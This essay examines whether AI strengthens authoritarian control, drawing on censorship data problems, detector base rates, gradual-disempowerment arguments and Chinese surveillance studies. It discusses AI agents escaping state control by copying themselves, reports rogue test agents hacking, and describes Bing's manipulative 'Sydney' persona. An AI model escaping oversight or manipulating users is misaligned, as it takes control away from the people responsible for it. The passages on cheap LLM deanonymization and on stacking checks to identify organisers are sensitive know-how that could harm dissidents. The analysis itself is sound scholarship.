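Most of the evidence for this view predates the AI of 2026. Pei's book appeared in 2024, and the yearbooks he uses record how many informants China had in earlier years, so they can't show how many it would need now. Informants are also easier to count from these yearbooks than software is. Pei says the technical details of the high-tech system are highly classified, so his method may understate what the system does.

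Weber agrees that the system has depended on informants and officers, but he thinks the Party wants to replace many of them. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a city-management system whose AI agents can carry out decisions instead of only suggesting them, and chose the Chinese cities of Yichang and Wuyishan to try it first. People still set the system's goals and approve crucial decisions. The launch shows what officials are willing to buy, though it is poor evidence that the system works.

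Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the past is a good guide. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that AI could still differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets, whereas AI might improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the software, so a better model cannot remove them. For the same reason, they say, a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. They concede that their thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be if AI becomes able to improve itself.

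A deeper difficulty is that legal authority itself depends on enforcers. If machines replaced them, whoever commanded the machines could ignore the law, and legal authority would no longer show who held power. China has not reached that point. Weber reports that its police robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone, and that the police follow the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders".

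## The view that AI would mislead the rulers who rely on it

A ruler would need accurate information from AI, whether it replaced the ruler's helpers or only made existing powers easier to use. Several political scientists doubt that a dictatorship would get it. Frightened people hide what they think and officials falsify what they report, so software trained on their words and figures could give rulers false confidence. A government might then watch its people more closely than the Stasi did and still not foresee a revolt, just as East Germany's leaders failed to foresee the one in 1989.

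### Scattered knowledge

Hayek gave an early version of this argument in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), an essay against central planning. He wrote that an economy runs on scattered knowledge, often about a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo, and that official statistics leave most of it out. Prices convey some of this knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. A planner who abolished prices would have to gather all these facts some other way.

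In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested that AI could gather information for dictatorships, so that their desire to concentrate information and power in one place, a handicap in the twentieth century, might become their decisive advantage in the twenty-first. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in "Spirals of Delusion" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022), and Farrell restated their case in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). They argue that officials whose careers depend on good figures will falsify them, and that a model trained on those figures will learn the falsehoods. Democracies have trouble with biased software too, but critics there can expose the errors before they compound.

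Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* describes an American case of errors compounding. Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed Oakland's 2010 drug arrest records into PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen. It recommended sending police to a mostly Black, working-class neighbourhood, although survey data showed that people used drugs all over the city. In a simulation, police who followed the recommendation made more arrests in the neighbourhood, which led the program to predict even more crime there. The researchers could spot the mistake because they had a survey that didn't depend on the police. Dictatorships run opinion polls too, but often let only officials read them.

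Farrell concedes that the 2022 article made plausible claims without testing them. Hayek's argument also applies only partly to controlling people, because that takes much less knowledge than running an economy. A police chief can stop a march without knowing where tin is scarce, but needs to know who is organising it and how many people would join. Those people have good reason to hide this.

### Yang's experiment

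The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem. When a government punishes criticism, some critics fall silent, some switch to coded language and others pretend to be loyal. Censors then delete part of what remains. Suppose 1,000 posts would have criticised the government openly, but nine in ten of their writers keep quiet and censors remove half of the rest. A model would then be trained on 50 examples of open criticism instead of 1,000, and those 50 would probably come from unusually careful writers. More repression would leave even fewer examples.

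In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang tested this on censorship. He started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. According to Pluralistic, people wrote them early in the pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain pandemic topics, so he treated them as a fair picture of what people thought. He also obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity, and used it to work out which posts censors would remove. He then simulated different amounts of self-censorship and false loyalty, and measured how well AI trained on the altered posts could censor.

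The AI became less accurate as repression increased. It did worst in a simulated crisis, when people stopped hiding their views and wrote things that were rare in its training data. Adding more posts by people who censored themselves made almost no difference. Posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter helped significantly, but the AI remained far less accurate than one trained on the original uncensored posts. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, point out the irony that free countries produce valuable data for repressive AI.

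This is the best direct evidence for the view, but it is a simulation. Yang measured accuracy against one company's model, which may miss things the Party would want to remove. That company had built its model under Chinese censorship and found it good enough to use, so the data problem evidently doesn't make automated censorship useless. One reader of Farrell's post questioned whether people reveal their true opinions in a crisis. Another noted that China's regime has lasted since 1949 with informants and reports from local officials, and may not need especially good data.

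Governments faced this trade-off before AI. In Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues' *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, a mathematical model of autocracy, censorship makes propaganda more effective but hides information that the government could use to decide whether to repress. Rulers can soften the trade-off by censoring selectively. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that China does this by letting the internet keep informing the central government while preventing people from using it to organise protests. If complaints about a corrupt mayor stay online and only calls to gather outside the mayor's office are removed, the government loses much less information than if it banned all criticism.

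### AI censorship in China

At a military parade in September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) describes a user who joked about "immortality" in a private message on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague it was meant for. The system's reach into private conversation is impressive, though a list of banned words could have caught the joke without AI.

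AI helps more with complaints that contain no banned word. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes 133,000 examples that someone had fed into a language model built to flag sensitive content. They include a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police who were extorting money from entrepreneurs. The leak is also some evidence against Yang's argument, since Chinese people had evidently not stopped writing such things.

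It is less clear how well the automation works. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, tested a censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They concluded that its main strength is profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Such a system could misjudge many individual posts and still give the police a useful picture of someone who has written thousands.

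Chinese companies still employ people to check the software's work. Law says that AI does the first scan and people judge the ambiguous cases. But ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* reports that reviewers who monitored the work of frontline censors checked around 50,000 items a day. Even in a twelve-hour shift, they would have less than a second for each item.

Censors in China also have to keep up with users who replace banned words with new puns and similar-sounding words. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (September 2026) reported that Beijing authorities had told platforms to upgrade their systems to catch new variants of banned material. The campaign, which mainly targeted fake, violent and vulgar AI-generated content, removed more than 5.61 million items, but that figure doesn't show how many the censors missed.

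Models also have gaps in languages with little online text. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) examines a law requiring platforms to delete and report content that undermines "ethnic unity". It describes models that would still write hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian, which suggests that their makers had not taught them to recognise it. The Chinese state is building datasets in minority languages to close this gap, but the improvement has not yet reached commercial models.

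Private companies do much of this work. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026) credits them with technical precision that the state lacks. The companies also have reason to exaggerate how well their products work, and an official who buys a system may not want to hear that it doesn't work.

### The calibration dilemma

Software that looks for threats usually gives each person or post a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as dangerous. A lower threshold catches more opponents but also wrongly flags more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They expect rulers to swing between flagging innocent people and missing opponents, lowering the threshold at tense moments and raising it after a backlash.

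They argue that better AI won't end the dilemma, for three reasons. First, real opponents are rare, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Second, people learn which signals attract attention and avoid them, so a model trained on last year's dissidents relies on outdated signals. Third, local officials adjust the numbers, reporting fewer incidents when Beijing demands stability and more when it demands vigilance.

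Their main example is the end of China's "zero-covid" policy. A health code on people's phones showed green, yellow or red, and the colour could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people's codes turned red, and they had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their savings. In November, demonstrators in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to detect. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

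This is weak evidence about predictive AI. Lockdowns angered people whose codes were accurate, and the economic strain gave the government another reason to retreat. In Henan, the codes turned red because officials wanted them to, not because the software made an error. But the episode supports the broader claim that rulers can collect enormous amounts of data and still misjudge the public. Carrozza and colleagues note that the movement against lockdowns grew over months despite heavy censorship and surveillance.

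Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when police already have a suspect and want to find or identify that person. They object to using it to search a whole population for people nobody yet suspects.

### A thousand organisers among ten million people

Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 protest organisers, and the police have a detector that flags 90% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 organisers. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,000 residents, which is 99,990 people. The share of organisers among those flagged is

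900 / (900 + 99,990) ≈ 0.9%.

More than 99 out of 100 people on the list have therefore not organised anything. If an officer took two hours to check each person on the list, checking everyone would take about 100 officers a year, and 100 of the organisers would still be missing from it.

A second check changes this a great deal. If it is equally good and its errors are independent of the first detector's, it flags 810 of the 900 organisers and only about 1,000 of the 99,990 others. About 45% of the people on the new list are organisers, and two officers could look into all of them in a year. The improvement is so large because each check multiplies the odds that a flagged person is an organiser by 90, the ratio of the two detection rates:

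1 : 9,999 → 90 : 9,999 → 8,100 : 9,999.

AI makes second checks quick. Software could read everything written by the 100,890 people on the first list, which would take human readers years, without checking the rest of the city again. A third independent check would leave 729 organisers and about ten other people.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they call a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach" because opponents are rare. Perfection may be impossible, but the arithmetic doesn't rule out a system good enough to frighten most organisers. Such a system's results depend on its error rate, which better evidence can lower. The dilemma remains in a milder form, because each extra check also misses some real organisers. The police have missed 190 of them after two checks and 271 after three.

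A ruler might not want a second check. The first list covers about 1% of the city, roughly the share of China's population that is already on official blacklists. A government willing to stop 100,000 people from travelling during a sensitive week could use the first list as it stands. The people wrongly listed would suffer, but the ruler would face consequences only if enough of them became angry enough to resist.

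### Would both checks make the same mistakes?

The reply depends heavily on the two checks being independent. If the first detector flags someone for a sarcastic joke, a similar model may misread it too. The table shows what happens if the second check still catches 90% of the organisers on the first list but repeats some of the first detector's false positives.

| Checks | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Share who are organisers |
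|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Second check, independent errors | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |
| Second check repeats 10% of false positives | 810 | 9,999 | 7.5% |
| Second check repeats half of false positives | 810 | 49,995 | 1.6% |

Even a modest overlap does a lot of damage, and there is good reason to expect some because different companies train their models on much of the same text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large open training dataset for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Several widely used commercial models could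 also complete distinctive phrases from this material. Two models from rival companies may therefore have learned about Chinese politics partly from the same official articles.

The police could make the errors in their checks more independent by using different kinds of evidence. One check might read a person's posts and the next might look at phone locations or payments, which sarcasm doesn't affect. But some innocent people would fail both. Journalists who cover protests and lawyers who defend protesters write about protests, attend them and call the organisers. The errors overlap for these people because their lives resemble an organiser's, and a better model of the same data might not tell them apart from organisers.

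### Foreign and private text

Models trained mostly outside China might escape Yang's problem, since their training data includes millions of people freely criticising governments. They also need fewer local examples. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a language model could learn to recognise a particular type of text accurately from a few samples, which would make dissenters easier to find. Models have improved greatly since then, and a censor could describe a new kind of joke in a sentence instead of collecting thousands of examples.

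Foreign text has limits, though. Law points out that Chinese people have less need for code on Western platforms, so a model learns little from their posts there about the latest puns on Weibo. He advises Chinese users abroad to write plainly so that they don't supply examples of coded speech. A model also has to learn about a new symbol before it can recognise it, but this may protect protesters only briefly. Once officials had seen the first photographs of blank sheets of paper, they could tell a model what to look for.

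Censorship also affects what foreign models learn. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang notes that Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in Chinese-language Wikipedia. Waight and colleagues further trained a small open model on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. This bias matters less for finding critics, because a model can praise the government and still recognise an insult to it.

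It matters more if leaders ask a model for advice. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that when the German company Aleph Alpha tested Chinese models on 967 sensitive topics, the models gave balanced answers only 17 to 41% of the time. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. An official who asked such a model why people were angry might get the Party's slogans back. The government could avoid this by keeping a franker model for itself, but someone would have to be willing to pass its answers on to leaders.

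Private messages may be more honest than public posts, and a government that can read them has a source that Yang's experiment left out. This advantage shrinks as people learn that the government is reading their messages. After a joke disappears from a private chat, its members will probably be more careful. Movements and purchases are harder to fake, because people still have to go to work and buy food. A government can learn a good deal from them about whom someone meets, but much less about what that person would do in a revolt.

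### What would settle the point

Researchers could repeat Yang's experiment with a current model, giving it only text from before a real crisis and then testing it on posts from the crisis that human readers had labelled. If its accuracy still fell sharply, better models would not have solved the data problem. Researchers could also test the reply about second checks by running two systems on the same accounts and counting the harmless people both flag. An overlap near 1% would support the reply, and one near 50% would largely refute it.

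Outsiders can rarely examine the AI systems that governments use, so they may have to judge whether AI misleads rulers from what governments do. A government that trusted its AI would have less reason to pay for informants and secret opinion polls, although it might keep them as insurance. The timing of policy changes would be better evidence. In 2022 China abandoned zero-covid after street protests. If AI were accurately informing leaders about public anger, they should more often give way, or make arrests, before the first protest.

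## The view that control would pass from people to the machines

A ruler who could govern only through AI and could not check its reports might be in charge in name only. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that everyone, including presidents and company owners, could lose control this way without anyone planning it or AI systems plotting to take over.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people's work and thinking, so they would collapse if they neglected people too badly. The researchers think this dependence is easy to underrate because no society has ever been without it. If AI could do the work and the thinking more cheaply, competition would push companies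 and governments to use it, and the institutions could then gradually stop doing what people want.

This view starts from much the same premise as the argument that AI would free rulers from needing other people, but it concludes that the rulers would become dispensable too, leaving no person in charge.

### The economy

Suppose one company's managers approve every purchase, while a rival lets AI do its buying. If the AI buys faster and better, the first company has to copy its rival or lose customers, even if the managers at both companies would rather make the decisions themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures in the same direction. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a person needs years of training. Employers must pay taxes and follow safety rules when they employ people, and few equivalent requirements apply to AI. People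 may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for work. The economy therefore mostly makes things that people want, using people's labour. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. If output grows tenfold while the workers' share falls to 10%, they will receive 100 units. They will be two-thirds richer but able to direct only 10% of output, down from 60%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that prosperity could hide it.

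In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. If AI companies in the example bid up the price of land tenfold, the workers' 100 units would buy only a sixth as much land as their 60 units did before.

Owners of capital might expect to stay in control, since they would receive what the workers lost. Kulveit and colleagues respond with the example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that ownership may not protect owners, but it does not show that machines would take control, because the aristocrats lost power to other people.

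### Culture

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limited the damage it could do. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading no matter how badly its human followers fared.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became part of the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent such behaviour, so the case also shows people noticing and correcting a problem.

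*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, treats deferring to AI as disempowering only in some cases, such as when it distorts what people believe or leads them to judgements that are not really their own. It adds that such cases could contribute to a gradual shift of control from people to machines, because teams of people and AI that neglected human values could still outcompete people working without AI if they were more efficient.

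### The state

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could reduce both needs. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments also need people to write, interpret and enforce the law, which they do with some discretion. Politicians might come to ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Elections would continue, but laws might become too complicated for voters or ministers to judge, and people might need more AI to review the AI's decisions. This would require very extensive automation. Farrell and Shalizi, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doubt that a bureaucracy could do without people even if AI were as capable as they are.

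If AI took most jobs, the government could try to protect people by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. This is the most convincing part of their argument about control, because a government that pays for nearly everyone's food and rent can threaten to stop.

### Rulers who use AI and rulers whom AI displaces

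When a ruler uses AI deliberately, people can at least say who is responsible, and a new ruler could change what the AI does. If AI has displaced the rulers, a new president might want to change course and be unable to.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues that the common fear of AI falling into the wrong hands misses the greater danger that it could escape the control of every state. He thinks dictators would be no safer from losing control to AI than anyone else. Authoritarian states govern people through punishment and loyalty, but they cannot jail an AI agent or frighten it into confessing, and an agent that simulates devotion to the Party has no real loyalty to it. Agents can also copy themselves and move across borders. Meanwhile, a growing number of citizens would have lost their work and have reason to resent the regime.

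Veitch is right that threats would not work on software, but a government could still retrain an agent, restrict its access or delete it. His argument therefore applies mainly to agents that the government can no longer reach. Agents could escape in this way. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions hacking by hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents in July, but breaking into computers does not show that agents could govern a country.

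### Can everyone lose control at once?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control without anything else gaining it. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This requires four things: the ability to choose and revise goals; a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and parts that do not work against each other.

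Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose automatic pricing systems reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. Neither bookseller could sell the book at that price, and neither pricing system had gained control of anything. A court that received more AI-generated fake evidence than it could check would also lose control without any AI gaining it. Control also depends on whose goals are at stake and at what level. The booksellers lost control of one price, but Amazon kept selling other books.

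This sense of "control" differs from Dahl's, in which one party gets another to do something. People could fail to achieve their own goals without anyone or anything directing them, so evidence that people are losing control is not by itself evidence that AI controls them.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) comes closer to saying that control would pass to the machines. It proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. Like a company, it can qualify without being conscious.

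One of their examples is a bank that freezes an account because its fraud-detection software flagged it. The software resembles a power to the customer, who cannot bypass it, but it is still the bank's tool because the bank can usually change its settings or overrule it. The proposal would fit this case better if the bank could not overrule the software either, perhaps because other banks refused to deal with anyone who ignored its warnings.

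### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already complained in a Harvard lecture that the industry largely accepted such a future. He said people shared this "silent consensus" because they thought that future was inevitable, even if they did not think it was good, and he urged his audience to reject the consensus. He published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus*, stating that the views were his own.

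On 25 November the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). It attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The article quoted a February interview in which Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

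Amodei replied the same day. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes". He said the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. The blogger Connor Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), thinks support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

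Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

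The dispute has little bearing on whether control will pass to AI, because it concerns what executives and employees want, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how control could pass without anyone wanting it. Amodei's distinction is more useful, but it becomes harder to maintain as AI takes on more tasks. Drafting a bill, estimating its cost, advising a legislator how to vote on it and interpreting it afterwards are all tasks. A legislature that gave all of them to AI would have handed over much of the work of governing without deciding to.

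### Switching the systems off

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that AI systems become harder for owners and voters to switch off or replace over time, because organisations redesign their procedures around a system and their staff learn to work with it. Kulveit and colleagues add that a company or country that gave up AI while others kept using it would fall behind its competitors. Laws could bind every company at once, but the more wealth people had to forgo under them, the stronger the incentive to evade them would be. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

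These replies show that switching AI off could be very expensive, but not that it would be impossible. In 2020 many governments closed much of their economies to slow a pandemic, though they did so at about the same time, so none fell far behind the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. A society that could still switch AI off, even at great expense, would not have reached that point.

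The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would fight back long before then. He criticises gradual scenarios for including the feedback that makes each problem worse but leaving out the feedback that would slow it down, such as protest and political conflict. Some resistance already exists. Castro cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, although many people also worried about electricity bills, which have little to do with who governs.

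Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the example also supports Jedlička. To make the example fit their view, they would have to show that AI would weaken voters in a way that tobacco money never did. They try to show this with their argument about taxes and soldiers, which depends on AI far more capable than is needed to draft a bill.

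The belief that nobody can stop the process may also help to bring it about. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, calls this belief a myth. He writes that AI companies say only the government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both cite a race with China. Companies and officials are explaining their own choices, and they could choose differently, though perhaps only together.

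### Is drift a form of control?

Even if the drift happened, it might not count as control in Dahl's sense. People who could no longer afford land because AI companies had outbid them would suffer badly, but nobody would be trying to make them do anything. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say a market is not an actor because it cannot make decisions, and the competition that drives gradual disempowerment is much like a market.

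The objection succeeds against much of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing power, and say this could happen without any deliberate action by AI. But some of the institutions they describe would still control people in the ordinary sense. For example, an automated benefit office might stop paying anyone who misses an appointment, under rules that no minister understands well enough to change. Claimants would keep their appointments for fear of losing their payments, even though no person was using that threat to get anything from them.

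### Few dates

Kulveit and colleagues do not say when this should happen, but they quote one forecast that does, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with 40 of those 50 percentage points falling between 2030 and 2040. He gave this as his own belief and did not derive it from a model.

They suggest things to measure instead of giving dates: the share of GDP that goes to workers and to AI, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and how complicated laws become. They do not say what values would be dangerous, but list this as a question for research. Rising wages would not count against their view either, because in their simplified model wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete. This makes the view hard to refute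 in its early years.

### Telling a ruler's power from a machine's

A falling share of income for workers would fit this view, but it would fit equally well with rulers using AI to stop depending on everyone else. In that case, presidents and owners should get more of what they order, whereas they should get less if control is passing to the machines.

The best test would be whether a government could take a decision back from AI. For example, a government with a secure majority and clear legal authority might order its courts to return sentencing from AI to human judges. If the courts did so within a few years, people would still be in control. If such orders kept failing in many countries, and investigators could find no official, company or foreign power that had blocked them, that would be strong evidence for gradual disempowerment. Governments struggled to replace old computer systems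 long before AI, so the failures would also have to become more common as automation spread. If the same few owners profited each time, it would be more likely that those owners were in control.

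## Whether cheaper surveillance makes people obey

Most predictions about AI and control assume that cheaper surveillance will produce more obedience. For that to happen, the watchers have to catch more of the people who break the rules, somebody has to act on what they find, and everyone else has to notice and change their behaviour. AI is already making it much cheaper to catch rule-breakers. The evidence on the other two steps comes mainly from China, and most of it concerns older tools such as facial recognition and police databases.

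### The falling cost of identifying people

People who criticise a government or an employer online often use a false name. This has protected most of them, because an investigator might need hours to identify one person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can now do it in minutes. The researchers removed names and links from accounts whose owners they already knew, then tested whether models could identify the owners. In the best result, the models found 68% of their targets, and 90% of the names they gave were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy.

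In one test on 338 people, an AI agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At that price, a government could try to identify the owners of 100,000 accounts for $100,000 to $400,000.

Lermen and colleagues think the models used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, so the main change is in cost. Databases had already made people easy to identify from structured records. Earlier research they cite found that a postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. AI makes people easy to identify from their ordinary writing too.

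Real dissidents would be harder to find than the people in these tests, many of whom had linked their accounts to their real names and so had probably never tried to hide. Most of the tests also guaranteed that the right person was among the candidates. Without that guarantee, more of the matches would be wrong.

American police can also track a great many cars. *20 Billion Scans a Month* (2026), by the campaign site DeFlock The USA, estimates that the camera company Flock Safety has more than 120,000 cameras in its network, making 20 billion scans a month. That would be about 70 scans for each of the country's nearly 300 million registered vehicles. Thousands of agencies search the shared database, according to the same site's *One Camera Network, Thousands of Police Logins* (2026). Storing number plates takes no advanced AI, but Hively (2026), in *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License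 Plates*, reports that the network also records pedestrians and the distinctive features of vehicles, in databases that police and private customers can search with AI. Reason's *The belated backlash against Flock cameras* (2026) describes growing public opposition, and Lartey (2026), in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*, reports that governments are trying to restrict cameras they had rushed to install, in some cases through state bans. But a driver who has never heard of the network has no reason to behave differently because of it.

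### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and almost 3 million government contracts. In 28,023 of these contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition.

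Local police bought more facial recognition software in the three months after unrest, which makes the software's effect on later unrest hard to measure. Places with a history of protest tend to have more protests later and also more facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make the software appear to cause protests. For this reason, Beraja and colleagues write that they "cannot directly estimate" how the purchases affected later unrest.

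The researchers instead used the weather, which police can't control. Rain, thunder and wind affect whether people turn out on a given day, especially when people elsewhere in China are already protesting. Suppose two cities have the same weather, the kind in which protests usually increase, but one has bought much more facial recognition software. If unrest rises less in that city, the software may be the reason.

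Unrest did rise less. In the main estimate, the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest was

0.92 − 0.23 × A,

where A is how far a prefecture (an administrative area, usually a city and its surroundings) stood above the average in past police purchases of facial recognition, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. With average purchases, the effect was 0.92. With purchases one standard deviation higher, it was 0.69, which is a quarter smaller. Purchases by schools, hospitals and state banks made no clear difference. This suggests that the reduction came from what the police did with the software, and not from a general enthusiasm for technology in some cities.

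The estimate is imprecise: its margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a halving. The weather also did not determine which cities bought the software, and those that did may have cracked down on protest in other ways too. Taking police hiring into account barely changed the result, but hiring is only one of many things the police could have done. The protests that weather can prevent are also likely to be the less determined ones, so software that discourages them might do little against more determined protesters.

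Beraja told MIT News that the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest". That seems fair, but the paper cautions against concluding that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

The police also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is good evidence that the technology can reduce the number of helpers a government needs, and it counts against Pei's view that technology saves China little, although hiring is only one part of police spending.

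### Cameras and the people who act on them

Cameras seem to do much less without facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues found that cameras alone did not reduce unrest, but that the two together roughly halved the effect of weather on unrest.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different data. The researchers used image-recognition software to locate surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street photographs from 577,637 places in China, then compared the cameras' positions with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests. Protests were less common only within about 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots, and there were some signs that they had moved to places 200 to 400 metres away.

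Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests overall, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. The researchers suggest that people can see and avoid a camera, whereas facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. This is a correlation, so the cities that bought the software may have differed in other ways. Both studies also count purchases, and some of the software may have gone unused. However, the studies measured cameras and protests differently and still found the same contrast.

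In China, neighbourhood workers do much of the follow-up on what cameras and software find. Guo (2024) interviewed and observed these workers for *Under Watchful Eyes*. Many neighbourhoods score them out of ten each month and deduct two to five points if they fail to stop a complaint from turning into collective action. Guo found that human and digital surveillance both reduced protests, but having more workers also made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, while having more cameras did not. The workers know the residents, so they can promise help to one person and warn another about the consequences of going further.

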